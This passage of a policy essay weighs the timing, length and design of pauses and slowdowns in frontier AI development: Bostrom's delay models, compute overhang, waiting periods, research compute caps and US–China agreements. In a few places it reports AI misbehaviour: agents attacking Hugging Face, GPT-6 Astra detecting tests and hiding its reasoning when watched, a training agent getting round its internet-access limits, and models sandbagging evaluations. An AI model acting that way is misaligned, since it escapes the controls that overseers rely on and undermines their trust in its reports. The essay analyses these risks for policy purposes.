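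In one of his scenarios, risk falls by 10% a year during the five years before the system is ready. Once it is ready, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for the next 12 months. Those 16 months cut the risk almost in half, which would take about six years at the earlier pace. The best pause after the system is ready is about 16 months if the risk was 50% at the outset, or three and a half months if it was 20%. In many of the scenarios, people should even hurry through the earlier years so that the faster decline starts sooner.

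Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations, and they are not measurements. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) offers some practical support for them. Amodei thinks pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argues that current models offer researchers almost endless insight into what can go wrong.

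This supports starting a delay later than 2023, but not as late as Bostrom suggests. Amodei wants to slow down before models reach critical levels of capability. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Bostrom's late pause assumes that a finished system causes no catastrophe before people launch it. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test of unreleased models, which makes that assumption hard to rely on. A developer that pauses with its most dangerous system already built needs containment strong enough to hold it while researchers work on it, and that containment may be missing.

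Supporters of an early pause add that nobody can stop AI development exactly when stopping becomes necessary. Governments need time to agree, and developers may recognise the danger only after they have passed it. A first pause would also leave behind inspectors, legal powers and experience that would make a second one easier. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, each month of hesitation will allow more progress than the last.

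An early pause could also make a later one less likely. Bostrom warns that if nothing bad happens, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to repeat it when it would help more. A company acting alone can also use its lead only once, so if it pauses to study today's models, it can't use that lead to study more dangerous ones later. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader whose rival starts six months behind can pause for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it, though that result depends heavily on how fast the rival is assumed to catch up.

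When to delay therefore depends on who is delaying. A single company has good reason to save most of its lead until it has a system that urgently needs study. Companies or countries that slow down together give up less of their relative position, and a joint slowdown takes a long time to arrange, so they should start earlier.

The length of a delay can also depend on test results. In another version of Bostrom's model, people are unsure how dangerous a new system is and test it repeatedly as they make it safer. In the scenario with five years of earlier research, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where the system is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can launch earlier when the results are good, but the average risk rises slightly.

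### Overhang

An overhang is computing power or ideas that build up during a pause and could make progress jump when the pause ends. In 2023, opponents of a pause noted that most proposals restricted training but not chip development. The amount of computing power a given sum could buy had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a decade, and a developer could use all of the improvement at once when the pause ended.

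When AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies, one reader responded that many technologies would not develop one, because their progress was limited by research on the technology itself. AI might be different because its bottleneck may be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not frontier development pauses.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the argument to *AI 2040*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a US–China deal to delay superintelligence. The deal would hold back software progress from about 2030 while the stock of computing power grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make a later intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would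 be 25 times as fast as it would have been without the build-up. If the deal collapsed in 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year could be over in a day.

A shorter delay reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Under the plan, computing power grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. At that rate, a two-year freeze on software progress alone would make a later explosion nearly ten times as fast. Slowing software progress instead of freezing it, or lifting the restrictions gradually, would leave a smaller overhang.

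How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous the explosion would have been anyway. Forethought notes that if it already had a 99% chance of causing extinction, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if the default risk was 10% and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion altogether, the pause could create the event it was meant to prevent.

The obvious remedy is to limit chips as well as training. Forethought considers banning the construction of new data centres and chip factories, then letting capability grow slowly through better software. Anyone who broke the agreement would have less computing power available, and a further pause would be easier to maintain.

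But limiting chips may make safety research harder. Developers with abundant chips could run very large models that reason in readable words, but a shortage may force them to rely on smaller models that reason in internal numbers people can't read. Software advances are also more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it leans towards limiting chips first because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more data centres later, but few would willingly destroy those they had already built.

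This convincingly answers the hardware part of the objection, but it doesn't address ideas. Researchers who keep working during a pause may discover methods that nobody is allowed to use, and a developer who broke the rules could adopt them all at once. Preventing that would require limits on research itself, which are much harder to check than limits on factories.

### Weak models and less careful developers

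Opponents of a pause also argued in 2023 that it would confine safety research to models no stronger than GPT-4, which they thought developers could already align fairly well. Alignment research had been mostly theoretical before large language models appeared, and in their view it had produced little of use. They expected that a pause would again leave researchers without suitable systems for testing plausible ideas.

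The argument was reasonable then, but it is much weaker now. Today's models can deceive, recognise tests and attack real computer networks, so researchers would have plenty to study if development stopped now. But the doubt behind Bostrom's windfall remains. Some failures may appear only in more capable systems, and safeguards developed on current models may not work on those systems. A series of slower steps, with time to study each new model, addresses this problem better than one long stop at a fixed level of capability.

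The worry about who would continue AI development during a pause is less dated. A pause that binds only careful developers leaves the work to others. Bostrom suggests that development might go underground or move to less cooperative states. He adds that a national security exemption might shift it from civilian companies to the military, where there could be less openness and less competent work on alignment.

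Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer alone relatively attractive, because it ends naturally when a competitor catches up, and until then no less careful company is ahead. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which is too short for a long delay. A wider agreement would allow more time, though it would give each party a reason to cheat. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

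Limits on chips also help here, because development can't easily move to a place without enough computing power. They become less effective as better software lets secret projects get the same result with fewer chips.

### The lengths people ask for

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers use the time to advance alignment. He wants progress to continue at a slower pace. For someone who puts the starting risk at 50%, the optimal delay in Bostrom's simple model is this long only if research can remove roughly 90% of the remaining risk each year. His version with a safety windfall gives a similar delay under less demanding assumptions. Most leaders could not sustain even a one-year delay alone, and Anthropic delayed its main training run by only six weeks.

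The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence by a decade. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to push its arrival from 2030 to 2040. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the slowdown includes a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities around 2035. The proposed delay is close to the 9.4 years that Bostrom's model gives when the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

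The decade is meant for alignment research, distributing AI's benefits, and preventing a few people from gaining unprecedented power, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Bostrom's simple model doesn't count the last two aims separately, so anyone who values them has a reason to wait longer than his tables suggest.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have criticised the proposal. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people must avoid the risks to enjoy the growth. The economy would also keep changing quickly during the slowdown. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. If AI short of superintelligence can bring so much change, a delay gives up less than a complete halt would. AI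 may still be slow to save lives, since Bostrom points out that new treatments have to pass long clinical trials before they reach most of the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. His own model also produces long delays under extremely pessimistic assumptions. With a starting risk of 99% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is about 35 years without discounting and 97 years with a 3% discount rate. If safety research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about how dangerous the technology is and how fast research can make it safer.

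An open-ended halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Even if no individual changed their mind, whoever was in charge at the time might always be young and healthy enough to favour waiting another few decades. A fixed end date would prevent this but would also oblige people to proceed even if safety research had failed.

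## Slowing development within one company or country

A company or government can slow AI development without waiting for anyone else to agree. It can postpone a large training run, keep new models out of AI research for a time, limit the computing power used for research, or delay the release of finished models. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without necessarily stopping it. Pacing need not affect the AI people already use. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could still use ChatGPT or Claude as before.

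In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the letter acknowledged that the technical and legal tools to do so did not yet exist.

Amodei wrote two essays about slowing AI development. In September, he gave two reasons for doing so: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He did not want companies to halt training.

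In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined US legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and he announced several steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, and asks whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it bound everyone.

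### Postponing a training run

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January because it wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large language model, in which the model gains its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

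UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic was using the time. Dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to compliance, monitoring and other safety teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. But Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research had continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

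An example with invented numbers shows why postponing a training run may delay capability so little. Suppose a run takes 12 weeks, and researchers make training 3% more efficient every week. If the company starts the run six weeks late, the improvements from those six weeks shorten it to about ten weeks. The new model then arrives four weeks late, so researchers use the old one for four more weeks. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, they lose less than a week's work, and later research milestones arrive about five days late. If the company had stopped all its research for six weeks, those milestones would have arrived six weeks late.

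Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. His median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated this effect. The extra time is therefore more useful for security work than for slowing AI progress. The delay may have been worthwhile if that work makes the new AI model's weights much harder to steal.

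Outsiders can't easily check a postponement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. The best evidence is the stock-market filing of 26 October, in which Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". Making a false statement there would be legally risky, so even this critic believes that the schedule changed. Evaluators with access to the company's schedules and computing clusters could confirm that a run had not begun. They would also have to check what the company did instead, because it could use the idle chips to run experiments or train an existing model further.

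### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a newly trained model to develop more capable ones. The AI Futures Project also calls it a deployment lag. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it is meant to keep AI-driven AI progress from accelerating out of control and to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

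He proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment and exempts alignment, security and other safety work. The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer period in August. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues considered allowing AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

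A waiting period slows development more when AI is improving faster. If models became twice as useful for research every year, a 90-day-old model would still be about 84% as useful as the newest one. If they became twice as useful every month, that model would be only an eighth as useful. Lifland and colleagues consider this an advantage because faster progress is more dangerous. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly also have little reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

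The rule also delays when a model that could sabotage research, or align its successor with itself, gets the chance to do so. Under the rule, the public may also get new models before the company's own researchers can build with them, so society would have some experience of a model before work on its successor was under way.

Lifland's December estimates cover two milestones, full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work:

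| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day wait slows development more than a one-time six-week postponement because it applies again to every new model. The delay roughly doubles between the two milestones because AI is improving fastest by then and using an old model is the greatest handicap.

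These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland calls both figures for the longer period highly uncertain. He assumes the 60–90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he describes as generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by advancing in small steps. The figures for 14 days assume Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, although the company has promised only an experiment. The estimates also depend on the group's expectation that AI research will speed up greatly. If chip shortages or slow experiments hold research back, the rule will delay it less, though a delay will also be less necessary.

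Even the generous estimate of less than half a year is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. To gain that much time, an agency would have to use its power to lengthen the period. Lifland recommends a longer period from the start.

To enforce the rule, auditors have to examine what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with some practice. They would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Much depends on who decides what counts. Anthropic decides for itself, and Tech Trenches compares this to a written rule for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore unless software enforces it.

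It is also unclear when the waiting period would start. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August proposal pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends, because developers often keep adjusting a model. A company could declare a model finished, let the waiting period run out and then train it further. The same reader worried that capabilities would build up during the wait without real-world feedback on alignment. This concern is serious if the model sits unused, but less so if the company releases it to the public or studies it intensively.

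### Research compute caps

A research compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may use for AI research and development, including experiments, training runs and AI agents that do research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay by felipecalerof, proposes a hard cap on total research compute and, below that cap, a tax that rises with use. A separate limit on any single training run would make evasion harder. The hard cap is for risks that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment or catastrophic misuse, and the tax is for harms that grow more gradually.

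Lifland and colleagues reach a similar result by setting minimums for other uses of computing power. A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. They expect some of the safety research to improve capabilities too, by about as much as another 5% of computing power would. Setting the minimum for customers at 100% would amount to a complete pause.

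A cut in research compute has to be deep to slow development much. By one median estimate, a company with a tenth of the research compute would go through an intelligence explosion about six times more slowly, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relation holds for smaller cuts, halving research compute would make the explosion last only about 1.7 times as long. In a hypothetical case where a company uses 60% of its computing power for research and the rule leaves it with the equivalent of 10%, the explosion would last about four times as long.

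*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which computing power matters more. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons, so a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. But the paper assumes that better software alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion. If it could, slower growth in computing power would slow AI progress less than the paper suggests.

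ChinaTalk argues in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power. This is reassuring to anyone worried about falling behind, but it also means that a moderate cap won't produce a large delay.

Auditors can check a cap more objectively than they can judge a model's risk, because they mainly measure how much computing power goes to each use. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of these judgements by requiring companies to publish the results of their safety work and most of the code. A company that used its safety allowance to make its models more capable would then be paying for research that its competitors could copy.

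Companies may keep their best methods out of published safety research to prevent leaks, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do no harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until they worked and only then raise the minimum to 25%.

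Regulators might also adjust the cap based on how capable new models are, which would give companies a reason to make their models underperform on tests. To catch this, auditors could train a model briefly on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and use AI to search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

A fixed percentage has the less obvious drawback that it gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, whereas a waiting period delays the later stages more. Felipecalerof prefers limits that regulators can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate, because nobody knows in advance when time will be most valuable. Slowing down and speeding up again too early might even leave less time for the critical period.

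Amodei's fifth principle would instead block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lifland thinks compute caps are more promising at present. He and his colleagues had earlier described a system based on risk assessments as the ideal, if regulators could run it well, but they warned that it would take longer to prepare and that companies would press the assessors for favourable verdicts.

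### Holding back release

A release delay restricts who may use a finished model but doesn't slow the growth of capability, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing. The developer can keep using the model in its own research while the public waits, which may widen the gap between what the company has and what everyone else has seen.

A release delay is the easiest restriction to check, because the public can see whether a company has released a product. Internal use and early access for selected partners are much harder to see. A government that also wants to slow capability growth would need to combine a release delay with a waiting period or a cap.

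Release delays are still useful against misuse, since they give the developer time to improve its safeguards, but they can also shrink its lead over competitors. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The US government imposed delays in 2026. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. Fortune described the policy as having few rules and little transparency. The delays show that the government can act quickly against a product, but they did not slow research on later models.

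### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had generally favoured faster development, but now said that OpenAI might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

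In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for its latest models. The pause covered work aimed at deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August while it tightened security and did more safety tests. These measures interrupted capability growth at one company for a few weeks.

The interruption did not settle whether the new model, GPT-6 Astra, was safe. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested in about half the tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A fixed-length pause gives researchers time, but it doesn't oblige the company to act on what they find.

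In September, after an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with uses that gave them tools. It resumed training once it had cut off internet access. The pause was mainly meant to stop a risky way of running the models, and any delay to capability was a side effect. Soon afterwards, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the improved GPT-6.2 followed in less than two months.

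Anthropic's steps of 30 November also differ in what they restrict. Postponing the run affects future capability slightly, and the 14-day rule could affect it more if it lasts. The hold on general release of new frontier models affects customers until the company gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic released products that were already finished as usual, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before his second.

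Tech Trenches takes these releases as evidence that Anthropic gave up little. That is a fair judgement of the company's sales this quarter, but a less convincing one of the training delay, which would mainly affect next year's products. The 14-day rule is the step most worth watching because, by Lifland's estimates, it would delay dangerous capabilities several times as long as postponing the training run would. It also gives companies practice with a method that governments may later require.

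The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, US companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei largely because he expects safety to require many years, whereas Amodei writes as though the right choices could make the risks very small without a long pause.

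### Self-interest, legal powers and rivals

Some critics see Amodei's proposals as an attempt by a leading company to write the rules for its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that rules designed for companies with large legal teams will shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. He also says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control its kill switch.

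Anthropic's share price is weak evidence for this suspicion. WPXI reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But Tech Trenches, which is critical of the company, notes that a major index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it.

Le Pogam's concern applies more to some rules than to others. A waiting period that covers only frontier models restricts the leading companies most and doesn't affect a small company until it catches up. Compute limits apply to every frontier company in the same way, so an official would struggle to use them against one that the government disliked. Rules based on risk assessments leave more room for favouritism. Mowshowitz supports requiring such assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

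The Institute for Progress is unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that any policy should avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that a few firms could use to concentrate power. They would prefer the government to define in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move staff and computing power into safer research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This spares companies an unnecessary slowdown, but it depends on somebody noticing the crossing in time.

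Legal authority is a harder problem. Lifland and colleagues claimed that the US government could require companies to slow down immediately, with little preparation. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that no existing federal statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The government might try the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to increase factory production, and using it to restrict data centres would invite a court challenge. The reader estimated that a new law and the rules to enforce it would take four to six years. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

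Neither comment is a legal opinion, though the first identifies a real gap. The export controls of 2026 gave officials a way to restrict finished models, but they do not establish that officials may limit research inside a company. Until Congress acts, outside checks also depend on the company's consent, which the company can withdraw when an audit threatens a training run.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might prevent AI companies from coordinating a pause. A company that slows down on its own avoids this legal problem but has to bear the commercial loss alone.

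Meanwhile, rivals keep releasing models. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". As Rodriguez explains, every week that one company holds back, the others have a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

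A company acting alone can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead of a few months, and Amodei wants Congress to bind every frontier company by law. A few hours after his second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different restriction, flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reported. A national law like the one Amodei wants would remove the pressure from domestic rivals but not from foreign ones. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, above all China.

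## Slowing development across rival companies and countries

A company may want every developer to slow down and still have good reason to keep racing. Suppose two companies are equally close to an AI system worth 100 points to whichever finishes first. If both race, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. If only one races, the chance is 30%, and if both slow down, it is 10%. Companies that make the same choice are equally likely to finish first, but a company that races against a slower rival has a 90% chance of finishing first. The table shows one company's average result using these invented numbers.

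| How the company counts a catastrophe | Its choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only as a lost prize | Race | 63 | 30 |
| Only as a lost prize | Slow down | 45 | 7 |
| As a loss of 100 points | Race | 33 | −10 |
| As a loss of 100 points | Slow down | 35 | −23 |

A company that treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the prize does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Two such companies will both race and expect 30 points each, though they could expect 45 each if both slowed down. A company that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points would rather slow down if its rival does, but it will race if it expects its rival to race.

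Checking for cheating can help even the less worried companies. Suppose two of them agree to slow down, but both go back to racing if one catches the other cheating in time. Cheating then brings a company 63 points if it stays secret and 30 if it doesn't. It stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time is above about 55%.

Many people inside the companies describe their situation this way. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. It describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

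No national law can bind both the United States and China. To slow AI development, either the two countries reach an agreement that lets each verify the other's compliance, or the leading country slows down alone and gives up some of its lead.

### What one country can do with its lead

Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, according to a December 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13–14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work closely. The six-to-seven-month figure draws on Epoch AI's comparison of public release dates. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead.

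The second figure relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP):

1. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

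Evidence for the third step is scarce. IFP relied partly on experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran when it distilled its R1 model.

These numbers also give a rough idea of how much of its lead the United States would lose under a compute limit. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If US companies permanently halved their computing power, the lead from their compute advantage would shrink from 13 months to about 10. That fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

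Distillation is only one way Chinese companies can follow American ones. They can also adopt efficient methods that American companies have already proved, or wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for far less. They can learn of promising techniques from blog posts or at parties in San Francisco. Spies can steal research secrets or a model's weights.

Companies that learn from the leader's models and copy its advances depend on the leader being ahead, so slowing the leader may also slow them. Suppose following gains Chinese companies six months of progress, and US companies hold each new model back six months longer. Chinese companies then have no new models to learn from for about six months, and the gap may hardly change. Under a cap on research, American companies lose ground, but they also produce fewer advances for others to copy.

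*Agreements Have a Clock* models how long a leader with a six-month lead can pause before a follower catches up. The follower takes 12 months, longer than the lead itself, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader and this help fades as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The 81% comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measuring Chinese companies.

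Chinese progress probably doesn't all come from following. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April that distillation can improve models only so much and that Chinese companies had made genuine innovations. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, borrowed knowledge is unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that understood a rival's new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept advancing.

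American companies are trying to make it harder for Chinese companies to follow them. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious use have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding the reasoning also protects coding less than mathematics, because a customer can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. In ChinaTalk's assessment, China has followed most closely in coding, the ability that matters most for automating AI research. The United States may therefore be able to wait safely for less time than its average lead suggests.

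The US government is also restricting China's access to chips. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. A US rule that took effect on 19 November covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with the Chinese company Moonshot who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all foreign computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests China's lag could grow to nine months.

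A bigger lead allows a longer slowdown, but the kind of slowdown matters too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a waiting period lowers the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world if the follower keeps racing. Because most of the delay comes late, the follower can catch up and have a highly capable system of its own. The waiting periods that Amodei and the AI Futures Project favour have this drawback, at least until China adopts them too. Setting minimums for other uses of computing power spreads the delay more evenly.

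### Two designs for an agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a ten-year delay, starts with a 2029 agreement between the United States and China that each can verify. The two countries let AI advance slowly until it matches top human experts in 2035, then pause frontier development until 2040.

The other design, from MIRI's technical governance team, would halt dangerous advances much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually cover almost every country. The coalition is meant to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research.

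| | *AI 2040: Plan A* | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Frontier training, which may take place only in inspected data centres, and the pace of better algorithms | Large training runs, concentrations of chips outside monitored sites, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Who verifies | Auditors from each country in the other's data centres and chip factories | Coalition inspectors, with independent checks by the United States and China |
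| What stays allowed | Slow development by several companies, and wide use of AI short of superintelligence | Current AI, small training runs, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars |
| How it ends | Development restarts in 2040 | Leaders lift the limits when conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly after decades |

The MIRI draft would limit total training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would apply to models well below the current frontier, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

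These thresholds would not work for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a capability that now needs a run at the 10²⁴ limit would need fewer than 10²² operations, and anyone could then train such a model without approval. One breakthrough could shorten that time. They report that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

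Plan A also slows the development of better algorithms, but it makes frontier research public instead of banning it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries gain confidence in their systems without fearing that the other will cut corners. Openness lets outsiders judge the risks and makes it harder for a company to hide a dangerous discovery.

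One reader of the announcement thought this did not remove the worst danger, because researchers might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted legal limits on what they could share. The AI Futures Project was open to stricter rules with enough political support, but it worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. It also said that a much longer halt, which the scenario includes as Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A".

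MIRI argues that a halt should be open-ended because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and five years might not be enough. Its draft would end the halt only if a research field had built a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and there was broad agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence. The draft also calls for strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development.

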